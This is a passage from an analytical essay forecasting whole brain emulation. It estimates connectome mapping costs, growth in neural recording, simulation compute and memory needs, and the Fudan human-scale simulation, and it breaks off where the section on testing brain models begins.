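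Schons's second reason is protein barcoding. E11 Bio uses viruses to give neurons genes for random combinations of 18 protein tags. Researchers stain the tags in several rounds, and each neuron shows up in its own combination of colours. If an axon disappears at a damaged section, software can look for the same combination on the other side. E11 Bio (2025) released the full method, called PRISM, and a pilot study in mouse hippocampus. Barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did and let the software match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

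The pilot covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres, or a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Payne planned to increase both the volume and the number of barcodes roughly tenfold every year, just enough to reach a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. Eighteen tags allow 262,144 barcodes, so about 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each one. That may be tolerable, because software can also use a neuron's position to distinguish it from others with the same barcode. Delivering the tags looks harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an advanced virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and the tags can spread unevenly within a neuron, so that the far end of an axon seems to carry a different barcode from the cell body.

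The third development, expansion microscopy, makes barcodes readable and could also make imaging cheaper. Payne expects it to match electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, which would cut Wellcome's imaging bill to $20–30 million. He also expects segmentation to become 10 to 100 times cheaper, which would cut its cost to $8–80 million.

Whether all this adds up to $100 million depends largely on wages. At $10 an hour, PATHFINDER's 7.4 million hours of proofreading would cost $74 million, and the total would be a little over $100 million at best. But Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, at which proofreading alone would cost $260 million to $780 million. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which seems the safer figure. Even this assumes that someone can combine tools that different groups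 developed on different kinds of images.

### The trend in cost per neuron

A simpler way to forecast is to extrapolate the cost per neuron. Schons gives about $16,500 for the 1986 worm wiring diagram and about $100 for recent work on small animals such as flies. If this 165-fold fall, or 7.4 halvings, took until 2024, the cost halved about every 5.2 years.

Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for about $1 billion would require a total cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. At the historical pace, the hundredfold reduction needed for a mouse (6.6 halvings) would take 34 years, and the 100,000-fold reduction needed for a human (16.6 halvings) would take 86 years.

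A single 80-fold cut in proofreading would lower the cost per mouse neuron from $1,000 to $12.50, a drop that would take 33 years on the old trend. If that trend then continued, the cost would reach $10 per mouse neuron in less than two years and one cent per human neuron in about 53 years.

| Starting cost per neuron | Years to $10 (mouse) | Years to $0.01 (human) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 34 | 86 |
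| $12.50, after an 80-fold cut | 2 | 53 |

The forecast depends almost as much on the starting cost. Wellcome's estimate of $7 to $21 billion for a mouse brain of 70 million neurons works out to only $100 to $300 per neuron, because the average mouse neuron is easier to reconstruct than a pyramidal cell. If that cost fell at the old rate, it would reach $10 per neuron in 17 to 25 years without any breakthrough.

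The human threshold also depends on the budget. Schons expects a first human connectome to cost about $100 billion, assuming that software does most of the proofreading by then. That would allow $1.16 per neuron, and the wait after an 80-fold cut would be about 18 years instead of 53.

A $1 billion budget for a human connectome could pay for almost no human labour. It comes to about one cent per neuron, which buys 3.6 seconds of proofreading at $10 an hour. Even at PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 9 million person-years. Imaging would also have to become much cheaper, since the 61-beam microscopes for a ten-year scan would cost at least $76 billion, or 88 cents per neuron. Of the scanning methods priced so far, only the untested light-sheet design with dissolving gel would fit the budget, at about 0.4 cents per neuron for equipment.

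### Why neurons make a poor unit

The forecast takes a trend based on worms and flies and applies it to mice and humans, but the work needed to reconstruct a neuron varies between animals. A fly neuron costs $100 and a mouse neuron $1,000, so moving from flies to mice sets the trend back by 17 years, even with the same tools. An 84-fold speedup would cut the time for a pyramidal cell from 40 hours to 29 minutes, about what a fly neuron takes now. Human neurons could set the trend back again, since some of their axons run from the cortex to the lower spine.

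Within one species, progress has been much faster than a halving every five years. In a 2018 study, tracing a fly neuron by hand took about 11.2 hours on average. By 2024, correcting an automatically segmented one took about half an hour, a halving every 16 months. Much of that gain came from replacing hand tracing with automatic segmentation, which a laboratory can do only once.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet draw a precise historical trend for reconstruction, because studies differ in image quality, computing power and what was traced. They recommend that laboratories report errors, computation and hours of human labour per cubic micrometre. The labour figure would at least allow comparisons between animals, and a few rough values exist. In 2019 Motta and colleagues spent 4,000 hours on a small block of mouse cortex, or about 120 cubic micrometres an hour. Proofreaders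 of the male fly reconstruction managed about 930. PATHFINDER's 67,200 would be far higher than either, but those two rates come from finished reconstructions, and nobody has yet proofread a large mouse volume at PATHFINDER's rate.

The Harvard-led hippocampus project could provide that test. Proofreading its 10 cubic millimetres would take about 74 person-years at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, less than twice the effort spent on the male fly. At the earlier rate of 800 cubic micrometres an hour, it would take more than 6,000 person-years.

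## How much of a living brain's activity can be recorded?

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm since 1986, but they still can't predict from it how signals travel through the animal. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi's team switched on individual worm neurons with light while filming the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The results often differed from what the wiring predicted, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Modellers therefore need recordings from living animals as well as wiring diagrams.

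### Why wiring leaves a model's parameters open

According to Schons, even a digital neuron with only a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable parameters, including the strength of each synapse and how fast the cell recovers after firing. Images of the tissue constrain some of these. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) notes that for some kinds of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial part of the variation in strength. But two synapses that look alike can behave differently, and one may not be working at all.

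Fitting the remaining parameters to recordings only partly solves the problem, because many settings can produce the same activity. For example, a recording of a quiet neuron looks the same whether its inputs are weak or its strong excitatory and inhibitory inputs cancel out. Kording and colleagues argue that more data alone won't remove this ambiguity.

An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by silencing the inhibitory cells and seeing whether the neuron starts to fire. The usual tool is optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify neurons so that light turns them on or off. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (Abdeladim, Jagadisan et al., 2026) describes a microscope with close to single-cell precision that can activate chosen sequences of neurons in one or several areas of the mouse cortex while recording the effects in other areas.

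### Electrodes, calcium imaging and voltage imaging

Electrodes pick up the voltage spikes that neurons produce when they fire. The most common electrode device in neuroscience, the Neuropixels probe, is a needle with hundreds or thousands of recording sites. It times each spike to the millisecond, but it only picks up neurons close to the needle, and inserting it damages tissue. Researchers also have to work out which neuron produced which spike. Recording with several probes at once captures between a few hundred and a few thousand neurons. Larger totals combine many experiments. One Allen Institute dataset, for example, has over 200,000 recorded units (presumed neurons) from 81 mice.

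Calcium imaging records far more cells. Researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires, and film the glow through a microscope. The calcium signal rises and fades too slowly to show individual spikes in many neurons, and a microscope that scans a large volume can return to each cell only a few times a second. The largest such recording sampled about a million neurons in the mouse cortex twice a second.

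Voltage imaging uses proteins whose brightness directly follows a cell's voltage, so it can show single spikes across many cells. It is much harder than calcium imaging because the brightness changes by only about 10%, compared with over 50% for many calcium signals, and the microscope has to image each cell hundreds of times a second. In *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) managed this by moving a mirror weighing about a hundredth of a gram back and forth to shift the focus through the brain. Their microscope imaged 30 planes, covering about 85% of the brain's volume, 200.8 times a second.

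Blood flow also interfered with the recordings, because it casts moving stripes that can swamp such a small signal. After discarding the affected cells, Wang and colleagues had usable recordings from 12,935 to 19,039 neurons in each of four fish. Zanichelli and colleagues had credited a 2023 version of the work with 25,000 to 33,000 neurons, from a single fish. In the published experiment, when the fish saw a flash of ultraviolet light, neurons in the brain's main visual area fired in a consistent order, from the outer side towards the middle, within about 200 milliseconds. Whole-brain calcium imaging, a slower method that takes about one image a second, would have merged the sequence into a single frame.

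All these methods work best when the animal's head can't move. In *CortexCAM*, Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026) recorded over 9,000 neurons across the cortex of freely moving mice, less than 1% of the record for mice with fixed heads. Worms are harder to record than their small size suggests because they bend constantly. Schons puts the best coverage in freely moving worms at under a third of their neurons, although Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings of about 150 neurons, or half the total, in about 60 moving worms. In adult flies, air-filled tubes and fat deposits get in the way of the light.

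### The best recordings so far

These methods can be compared by the measure mentioned earlier, the number of neurons recorded at once multiplied by the samples taken per second, with the sampling rate capped at 200 per second. Without the cap, electrodes would score much higher because they sample tens of thousands of times a second, which researchers do partly to tell neighbouring cells apart. With the cap, 5,000 neurons recorded by electrodes score a million per second, the same as 500,000 neurons imaged twice a second.

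The table gives this measure for the best recordings. The last column compares each with a recording of every neuron at 200 samples a second, using the neuron counts given earlier.

| Recording | Neurons at once | Share of neurons | Samples per second | Neurons × rate | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | 150 | 50% | 1.7 | 255 | 0.4% |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | 80,000 | 80% | 1 | 80,000 | 0.4% |
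| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 19,039 | 19% | 200 | 3.8 million | 19% |
| Mouse cortex, calcium | 1 million | 1.4% | 2 | 2 million | 0.014% |

The voltage recording from a fish now scores higher on this measure than the million-neuron recording from a mouse. The worm's low score matters less because few of its neurons seem to spike, and most may not need to be sampled 200 times a second.

The percentages for zebrafish are uncertain because researchers disagree about how many neurons a larva has. Wang and colleagues use an estimate of 78,000, so they describe their recording as about a quarter of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use 100,000. A newer reconstruction by Janelia, Harvard and Google has about 140,000. By that count, the 80,000-neuron recording covers 57% of the cells instead of 80%. Some of the difference may come from the fish's age and from what each group includes, but "80%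 of the brain" is probably too high.

### Extrapolating the trend

Schons says that electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. For today he gives a million cells at about 20 times a second, which would be 20 million measurements a second, but he rounds the total to 10^6. The sampling rate is probably the mistake, since Zanichelli and colleagues put the million-neuron recording at 2 samples a second, and 2 million is much closer to his rounded total. At 2 million, the data rate has grown 2,000-fold in about 40 years, doubling about every 3.6 years. Using the new zebrafish record instead gives a doubling time of about 3.4 years.

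Other estimates of the trend differ somewhat. The State of Brain Emulation summary sheet gives a doubling time of 4.3 years, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a roughly hundredfold increase since 2008, which implies a doubling time of 2.6 years.

Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Reaching those rates from 2 million measurements a second would take 12.8 doublings for a mouse and 23 for a human.

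| Growth estimate | Doubling time (years) | Years to a whole mouse brain | Years to a whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold per decade since the 1980s | 4.3 | 55 | 99 |
| From 1,000 to 2 million in 40 years | 3.6 | 47 | 84 |
| Hundredfold since 2008 | 2.6 | 33 | 59 |

If the million neurons really had been sampled 20 times a second, the waits would be about 26 and 55 years.

The threshold could also be too low. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) argues for 1,000 samples a second, because the exact timing of spikes affects how networks behave and how synapses change. This would raise the threshold fivefold and, at a doubling time of 3.6 years, add more than eight years to the time needed to reach it.

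A bigger problem is that the trend combines two technologies, starting with electrodes and ending with microscopes, and much of the growth came from the switch. The number of neurons recorded by electrodes alone has doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from several thousand neurons to a mouse's 70 million would take about a century. Another switch that brought a similar gain would need a method that works deep inside a living brain, which physics makes difficult.

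### Physical limits

Brain tissue scatters light. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that visible and near-infrared light travels 25 to 200 micrometres, on average, before it scatters. If the average is 100 micrometres, the fraction of light that crosses d micrometres of tissue without scattering is e^(−d/100). About one photon in 22,000 crosses one millimetre without scattering, and about one in 485 million crosses two. A mouse brain is several millimetres deep, but three-photon microscopy, which uses longer wavelengths that scatter less, typically reaches only 1 to 1.3 millimetres.

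There is also little room to increase the laser power. The million-neuron mouse recording used light beads microscopy, which scans many depths almost simultaneously. *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation*, a review of such instruments, describes the method as limited only by how much radiation the tissue can tolerate and by the nature of fluorescence.

Researchers could avoid the scattering by putting tiny sensors throughout the brain, but sensors produce heat. Marblestone and colleagues assume that brain tissue can be 2 °C warmer than the blood for some hours without severe damage. On their figures, blood carries away about 0.038 watts per gram of brain for each degree of difference, so a half-gram mouse brain can lose

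0.038 × 0.5 × 2 ≈ 0.04 watts,

or 40 milliwatts. Shared among 75 million neurons, this is about half a nanowatt each. Sending one bit per neuron every millisecond would produce 75 billion bits a second and leave about half a picojoule (10^−12 joules) for each bit. More realistic recordings would need up to 100 times as much data, and so a hundredth of the energy per bit. Marblestone and colleagues concluded that wireless sensors would need far more efficient electronics. Their estimate leaves out some of the brain's natural cooling, and recordings shorter than two or three minutes could use more power.

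Sensors and wires also take up space. Marblestone and colleagues guess that a brain can tolerate losing 1% of its volume, or 4.2 cubic millimetres in a mouse. A needle 50 micrometres wide and 5 millimetres long occupies about 0.01 cubic millimetres, so around 430 would fit within that limit. Even if each recorded 1,000 different neurons, they would cover only 430,000, or 0.6% of the mouse brain's neurons.

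These estimates are rough and don't prove that recording a whole mammalian brain is impossible. Marblestone and colleagues discuss light detectors embedded in the tissue, and molecules that would record a neuron's activity in DNA for researchers to read later. But the extrapolated dates assume that some such method will work on schedule, so they are better read as the earliest plausible dates than as forecasts.

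### Inferring function from structure

The plan to learn the relationship between structure and function in small animals would avoid most of these problems. It would also lower the recording threshold from 17.2 trillion measurements a second to what a larval zebrafish requires, which is 20 million for 100,000 neurons or 28 million for 140,000. Wang and colleagues have reached 3.8 million. A further five- to sevenfold increase would take about 9 to 10 years if the recording rate doubles every 3.6 years, or 6 to 7 years at the faster pace since 2008.

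Zebrafish larvae usually become too pigmented for whole-brain imaging after a week or two. Janelia, a research campus near Washington, D.C., is investing in *Danionella*, another tiny transparent fish, and hopes to image activity across its entire brain. According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026), the number of scientists there who study it is likely to grow from about 10 to 100 or more.

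Kording and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for using such data. They want to build an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler", a machine-learning model that would take images of brain tissue showing the wiring, the shapes of the cells and the molecules at each synapse. From these it would estimate the parameters a simulation needs, such as how strongly and how quickly a synapse acts. Each estimate would be a range of probable values, because the images don't contain enough information to determine every parameter exactly. For example, images of a dead brain don't show which modulating chemicals were active at a given moment, though the receptors give some clues about how the cell would respond to them.

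To train the compiler, researchers would test a piece of living tissue, for instance by stimulating neurons or applying drugs, and then image it. The compiler only has to learn how synapses and parts of neurons behave, so they wouldn't have to record a whole circuit. If a synapse of a given type works similarly wherever it occurs, small samples could be enough for a large brain. Kording and colleagues think the training data must cover hundreds of types and states of synapses and cells, with several kinds of intervention for each.

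They compare the idea to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and owed much of its success to a large standard dataset. The proposal's main weakness is that no equivalent dataset exists for synapses. Some evidence supports the idea, since software can already infer which neurotransmitter a neuron uses from electron microscope images, and the genes a cell expresses predict some of its electrical properties. But each of these results covers only part of the method, and nobody has yet used it to translate a piece of imaged tissue into a working model.

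Kording and colleagues suggest the retina as a first test, since experimenters can control the light entering it and record the spikes it sends out. They accept that the programme fails if the method doesn't work even there. Tests in the worm could then show whether molecular labels improve on predictions made from its wiring alone. For a forecaster, success in the retina would be more informative than another doubling in the number of neurons recorded, because it would be early evidence that emulating a large brain doesn't require recording all of it. The proposal itself is weaker evidence, because many of its authors develop the tools it would use, and two of them, Arkhipov and Shiu, also co-wrote the 2025 report that recommends the same strategy.

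### Aligned datasets

An aligned dataset combines activity recordings and a connectome from the same animal. The largest from a mammal is the MICrONS sample of mouse visual cortex. Researchers recorded about 75,000 of its excitatory neurons 6 to 10 times a second, over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each (nearly 19 hours in total).

The zebrafish dataset from Janelia, Harvard and Google is the first to cover a whole vertebrate brain. The project's website, *Fish Fire&Wire*, describes a six-day-old larva with about 140,000 neurons, along with its sense organs and the nerve connections to its muscles. The team has matched activity to wiring cell by cell, and *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) reports that this worked for most of the neurons. Before the team sliced its brain, the fish swam along with moving patterns, steered towards light, reacted to flashes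 and gave up swimming when its efforts had no effect.

Janelia expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years, or half an hour per neuron, about the same as for a fly. Other laboratories can request snapshots of the unfinished data, provided they don't submit papers based on them before December 2027. Published tests of whether this fish's wiring predicts its activity may therefore be scarce until 2028.

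Even when finished, the dataset will lack much of what Kording and colleagues want. The activity comes from calcium imaging at about one sample a second, which is too slow to show spikes, and the listed features include no molecular labels. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection of the larval zebrafish brain* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) provides some of these labels for a different fish. It maps a seven-day-old larva and uses genetic markers to label over 40,000 of its neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. A useful milestone would be a single animal with fast voltage recordings, a connectome and molecular labels, ideally with tests in which researchers switched neurons on and off.

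### The missing plasticity rules

A model with perfect parameters would reproduce a brain as it was at one moment. To keep behaving like the animal, it would also need rules for how activity changes its synapses. Researchers have measured these rules less well than anything else an emulation needs.

To discover such a rule directly, researchers would have to measure a synapse, record the activity that reaches it for hours or days, then measure it again. Mapping destroys the brain, so a connectome provides only one measurement of each synapse. Researchers can record from a living animal, but the recordings don't measure the strength of each synapse, and they cover little of the animal's life. The longest fly recordings run for about 15 hours, under 1% of the life of a fly that reaches 75 days. The 19 hours of recordings from the MICrONS mouse cover about a thousandth of a typical laboratory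 mouse's life. Researchers can also study synapses in slices of tissue, but it is uncertain how well rules found there apply to a behaving animal.

Cheaper connectomes might help a little, since researchers could compare the wiring of trained and untrained animals. But wiring also differs between individuals for other reasons. Even among worms of the same age and sex, which have unusually similar nervous systems, 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ. Changes caused by learning would therefore be hard to pick out without many animals.

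Learning also depends on chemistry that electrical recordings miss. For a zebrafish larva to form a lasting memory that a stimulus is harmless and can be ignored, its neurons have to make new proteins. Signalling chemicals such as dopamine and the neuropeptides affect circuits over seconds to hours, and most still can't be observed in a living brain. Chemists have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but fluorescent sensors exist for only a small fraction. Kording and colleagues want their compiler to predict plasticity too, but their proposed synapse test covers only short-term plasticity.

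No established trend line tracks any of this. The standard measure of recording leaves out duration, although Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that future editions could include it. A better indicator for plasticity might be the number of synapses that researchers have measured repeatedly in living animals, multiplied by the number of days they followed them. Until someone tracks this figure over time, forecasters can extrapolate to estimate when an emulation with fixed synapses might arrive, but they have no comparable way to do so for one that learns.

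## What does the size of a brain simulation show?

In 2023 a team at Fudan University reported running 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, with wiring it estimated from brain scans. The importance of this neuron count for forecasting depends on what the computer calculates for each neuron and where the model's numbers come from.

### What the computer calculates

Many very large simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose state is mainly one voltage, V. At every time step Δt, the program applies a rule such as

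V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt ÷ τ) × (E − V(t)) + input

Here E is the neuron's resting voltage, τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks back to rest, and the input is the combined effect of the neuron's synapses. Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds and each step lasts 1 millisecond. A neuron at −60 millivolts is 10 millivolts above rest, so its voltage falls by a twentieth of that, or 0.5 millivolts. If its synapses add 2 millivolts, it ends the step at −58.5. When the voltage crosses a threshold, say −50, the program records a spike, resets the voltage and sends the spike to every neuron that receives input from this one. The current at each receiving synapse jumps, then fades over the following steps.

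Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating a point neuron takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into segments, gives each its own voltage and ion channels, and calculates the current flowing between neighbouring segments. This takes far more computation, since even one compartment with realistic ion channels needs from a few hundred to over a thousand operations per millisecond. But a multi-compartment model can reproduce effects that a point neuron can't, such as a branch that responds strongly only when several inputs arrive together.

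Most of the work is in the synapses, however, because there are so many of them. Their total cost is

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × updates per second × operations per update

The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* works this out for a human brain with five compartments per neuron:

86 billion × 2,000 × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 14 × 10^18

That is 14 exaflops, or 14 billion billion operations a second. Updating the neurons themselves accounts for about 2% of the total. The essay's author says Claude wrote most of the appendix containing this calculation, but the numbers of operations per neuron and per synapse come from Zanichelli and colleagues' data, and the multiplication is correct. The number of synapses is the least certain factor. The update rate is partly the modeller's choice, and updating every 1 millisecond instead of every 0.1 milliseconds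 would cut the total tenfold.

### Requirements for a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two models, one with point neurons and simple synapses, and the other with five-compartment neurons and synapses whose strength varies with recent use. Neither forms lasting memories. The website version of their report gives 1–2 terabytes of memory and 5–10 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) for a mouse, and 1–3 petabytes and about 10 exaflops for a human. The lower memory figures appear to be for point neurons and the higher ones for five-compartment neurons.

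How much arithmetic point neurons save is less clear. The website's range for the mouse allows at most a twofold difference, but by the essay's estimate the five-compartment model needs roughly 100 times as much arithmetic as point neurons. The table includes both possibilities.

| Brain | Level of detail | Memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Point neurons | about 1 terabyte | 0.1–5 petaflops |
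| Mouse | Five compartments | about 2 terabytes | about 10 petaflops |
| Human | Point neurons | about 1 petabyte | 0.14–10 exaflops |
| Human | Five compartments | about 3 petabytes | 10–14 exaflops |

The preprint gives only about 0.1 petaflops for a mouse, 50 to 100 times less than the website. It seems to leave out the synapses. It assigns each neuron 0.3 to 4 million operations a second, or 0.02 to 0.28 petaflops for 70 million neurons. But 2 terabytes of memory would hold about 125 billion synapses at the essay's figure of 16 bytes each. Updating all of them 10,000 times a second, with eight operations per update, takes 10 petaflops, the top of the website's range. The website's figure is therefore safer for a model that updates every synapse at every step. Even that figure may be low, because the website's density of 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre implies over 200 billion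 synapses in a whole mouse brain.

### Why memory and links run out first

An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. (Its much higher advertised speeds come from circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers, which brain simulations can't use.) The essay calculates how many H100s a real-time, five-compartment human model would need:

- 34,000 to hold the model in memory;
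- 209,000 to do the arithmetic;
- about 9 million to read the synapses from memory fast enough.

The last number is so large because each synapse update reads 16 bytes but does only eight operations, or half an operation per byte. An H100 can do about 22 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it would spend almost 98% of its time waiting for data. The essay forecasts the equivalent of 40 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2026. The arithmetic would take about 0.5% of them, and reading the synapses at every step would take 23%.

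The links between chips cause a similar problem. A neuron on one chip may send spikes to neurons on thousands of others, and each chip must receive its incoming spikes before it can finish the step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for links. Over a decade, those rates compound to 243-fold for arithmetic, about tenfold for memory bandwidth and about fivefold for links. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory.

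Programmers can avoid much of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If a neuron fires once a second and the program takes 10,000 steps to simulate that second, its synapses only fade predictably in most steps, so the program can calculate the fading all at once when the next spike arrives. The essay estimates that this event-driven method would cut total arithmetic 10- to 50-fold. Memory capacity would then be the limit, since the computer has to store every synapse, active or not. A real-time human model, including the extra data needed for learning, would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

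That estimate is speculative. The published speed tests behind it cover networks on a single chip, and the lower figure assumes that modellers can delete most of the weakest synapses without harm. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that the savings shrink in densely connected networks with a lot of spiking.

### The Fudan simulation

Lu, Zeng and colleagues reported the main figures for the Fudan simulation in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), though Schons dates the simulation to 2024. They simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), in 1-millisecond steps. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times. The commonly quoted speed, 1/120 of real time, is for the higher firing rate. Schons says the run covered about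 five minutes of biological time, which would take ten hours at that speed.

The totals work out at 556 synapses per neuron. Schons rounds this to 600 and considers it five to ten times too low. The simulation's true average may have been even lower. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 1,000 inputs per neuron in most of the brain but only 100 in the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons. Those settings produce 23.9 trillion connections, half the reported number. The team may have counted each connection twice, once for its fast receptors and once for its slow ones. If so, the average neuron had only about 280 connections.

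The wiring came from MRI scans of one of the researchers, Jianfeng Feng. The team divided his brain into cubes 3 millimetres across and gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A cube of cortex had about 834,000 neurons on average. The team used diffusion MRI, which detects bundles of nerve fibres, to estimate the probability that neurons in one cube connect to neurons in another. The program then chose individual connections at random according to those probabilities. Diffusion MRI doesn't show which way a fibre carries signals.

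No one measured the strengths of the synapses either. The team fitted a smaller model, with 200 million neurons, to scans of blood oxygen in Feng's brain, then drew the strengths for the full model from the resulting distributions. The full model has enough neurons of an acceptable type for a minimal brain emulation, but it lacks the accurate connectome that the definition requires.

The run confirms that arithmetic isn't the main limit. Each GPU had a theoretical peak of about 9 trillion operations a second but reached only 54 billion, or 0.6%, while updating voltages. Memory determined how many neurons fitted on each chip. To test the software, the team placed a small network inside the large one and recomputed it on ordinary processors. The spike times matched exactly, which is good evidence that the GPUs solved the equations correctly but no evidence that the equations describe Feng's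 brain.

### Neuron count as an indicator

Fudan's was not the first simulation with tens of billions of neurons. The table lists it with three earlier runs and one later one.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, "cat-scale" cortex (2009) | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | about 12,000 |
| IBM, Compass (2012) | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Point | 388 |
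| Human-scale cerebellum, Japan (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 |
| Fudan, human brain (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65–119 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | about 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 |

In the newest entry, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers, including a group at the University of Electro-Communications (2025), simulated 86 connected regions of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation has only about as many neurons as a mouse-scale model that IBM ran before 2009. It used almost the same computing capacity per simulated second as Fudan's slowest run (measured as each machine's peak speed multiplied by the time it took), but Fudan's run had 8,600 times as many neurons.

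Anton Arkhipov, who co-led the Fugaku work, told GeekWire that a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons could also fit on the machine. It might run very slowly, because the mouse model already used all of Fugaku. If running time grew in proportion to neuron count, simulating one second of macaque brain activity would take over five hours. Arkhipov also cautioned that getting a model to run doesn't make it accurate or complete. The mouse model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust whole circuits) and no detailed sensory input.

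Neuroscientists had a similar argument in 2009, when IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. Henry Markram, who led the competing Blue Brain Project, called the claim a hoax in an open letter. He objected that IBM's neurons were points, without branches or realistic ion channels. The model used anatomical data from cats, which was an improvement on IBM's earlier models, whose connections were completely random. But IBM based the comparison with a cat on the number of neurons and synapses, and nobody had shown that the model worked like a cat's brain.

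Markram's own approach was to add detail. Blue Brain began in 2005 and simulated a small column of rat cortex down to its ion channels, using data from about 15,000 experiments. It led to the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. One of the project's goals, according to *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, was to build the infrastructure to simulate a "draft human brain model". The leader of the Fudan project writes in *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI* that the effort quickly fell apart. He considers The Virtual Brain one of its greatest successes. This software models each brain region with one set of equations, without simulating individual neurons, and has entered a clinical trial for epilepsy in French hospitals.

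Larger models haven't necessarily behaved more like brains either. In *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, Eliasmith (2014) complained that the big models from IBM and the Human Brain Project showed no interesting perceptual, motor or cognitive behaviour. Eliasmith's own model, Spaun, showed such behaviour with only 2.4 million neurons. But Spaun isn't an emulation, because Eliasmith's group designed it to produce that behaviour within known anatomical limits and did not copy its wiring from a brain.

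There is some evidence that size matters. In *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the Fudan team varied the number of neurons in a model of one person's cortex and deeper regions from 50 million to 20 billion. Larger models matched that person's brain scans more closely, and at 20 billion neurons the average correlation with the resting scans was 0.62. But each point in a scan averages the activity of a huge number of cells, so some of the improvement may come from averaging over more model neurons, which reduces random noise. The match also got worse when the team replaced long-range connections with local ones, so the wiring mattered too.

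The worm is a better test of whether computing power limits emulation. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times what a worm needs, and a gaming computer today can run a fly's brain. Yet neither animal has been convincingly emulated. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 summary sheet names experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier.

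A large simulation gives a forecaster evidence about hardware. If a computer can run a model with a given number of neurons and synapses, at a given level of detail and a useful speed, hardware no longer prevents an emulation of that size and detail. Fudan's run comes close to showing this for a human brain modeled with point neurons, though it had too few synapses and ran at a fraction of real-time speed. Further growth in neuron count would barely help predict when an accurate model will arrive.

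Hardware could become the constraint again. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level of detail, and the upper end is far beyond any existing machine. Fitting a model to data may also require running it many times, and Zanichelli and colleagues did not estimate how much computing that would take. Testing an emulation that learns would require long runs, and at the slower of Fudan's speeds, simulating one year of experience would take about 119 years.

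## How can one tell whether a brain model works like the brain it copies?

A brain model can run at a useful speed and still behave nothing like the animal. Researchers can test it in four main ways, each harder to pass than the one before. The model should

- predict neural activity that its makers held back;
- predict what happens when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off;
- control a body and behave like the animal in situations outside its training;
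- learn what the animal learns from the same experience.

Zanichelli and colleagues say the lack of standard evaluation criteria is one of the field's main problems. They want tests to include behaviour and responses to controlled interventions, because predicting activity is not enough by itself.

### Predicting held-out activity

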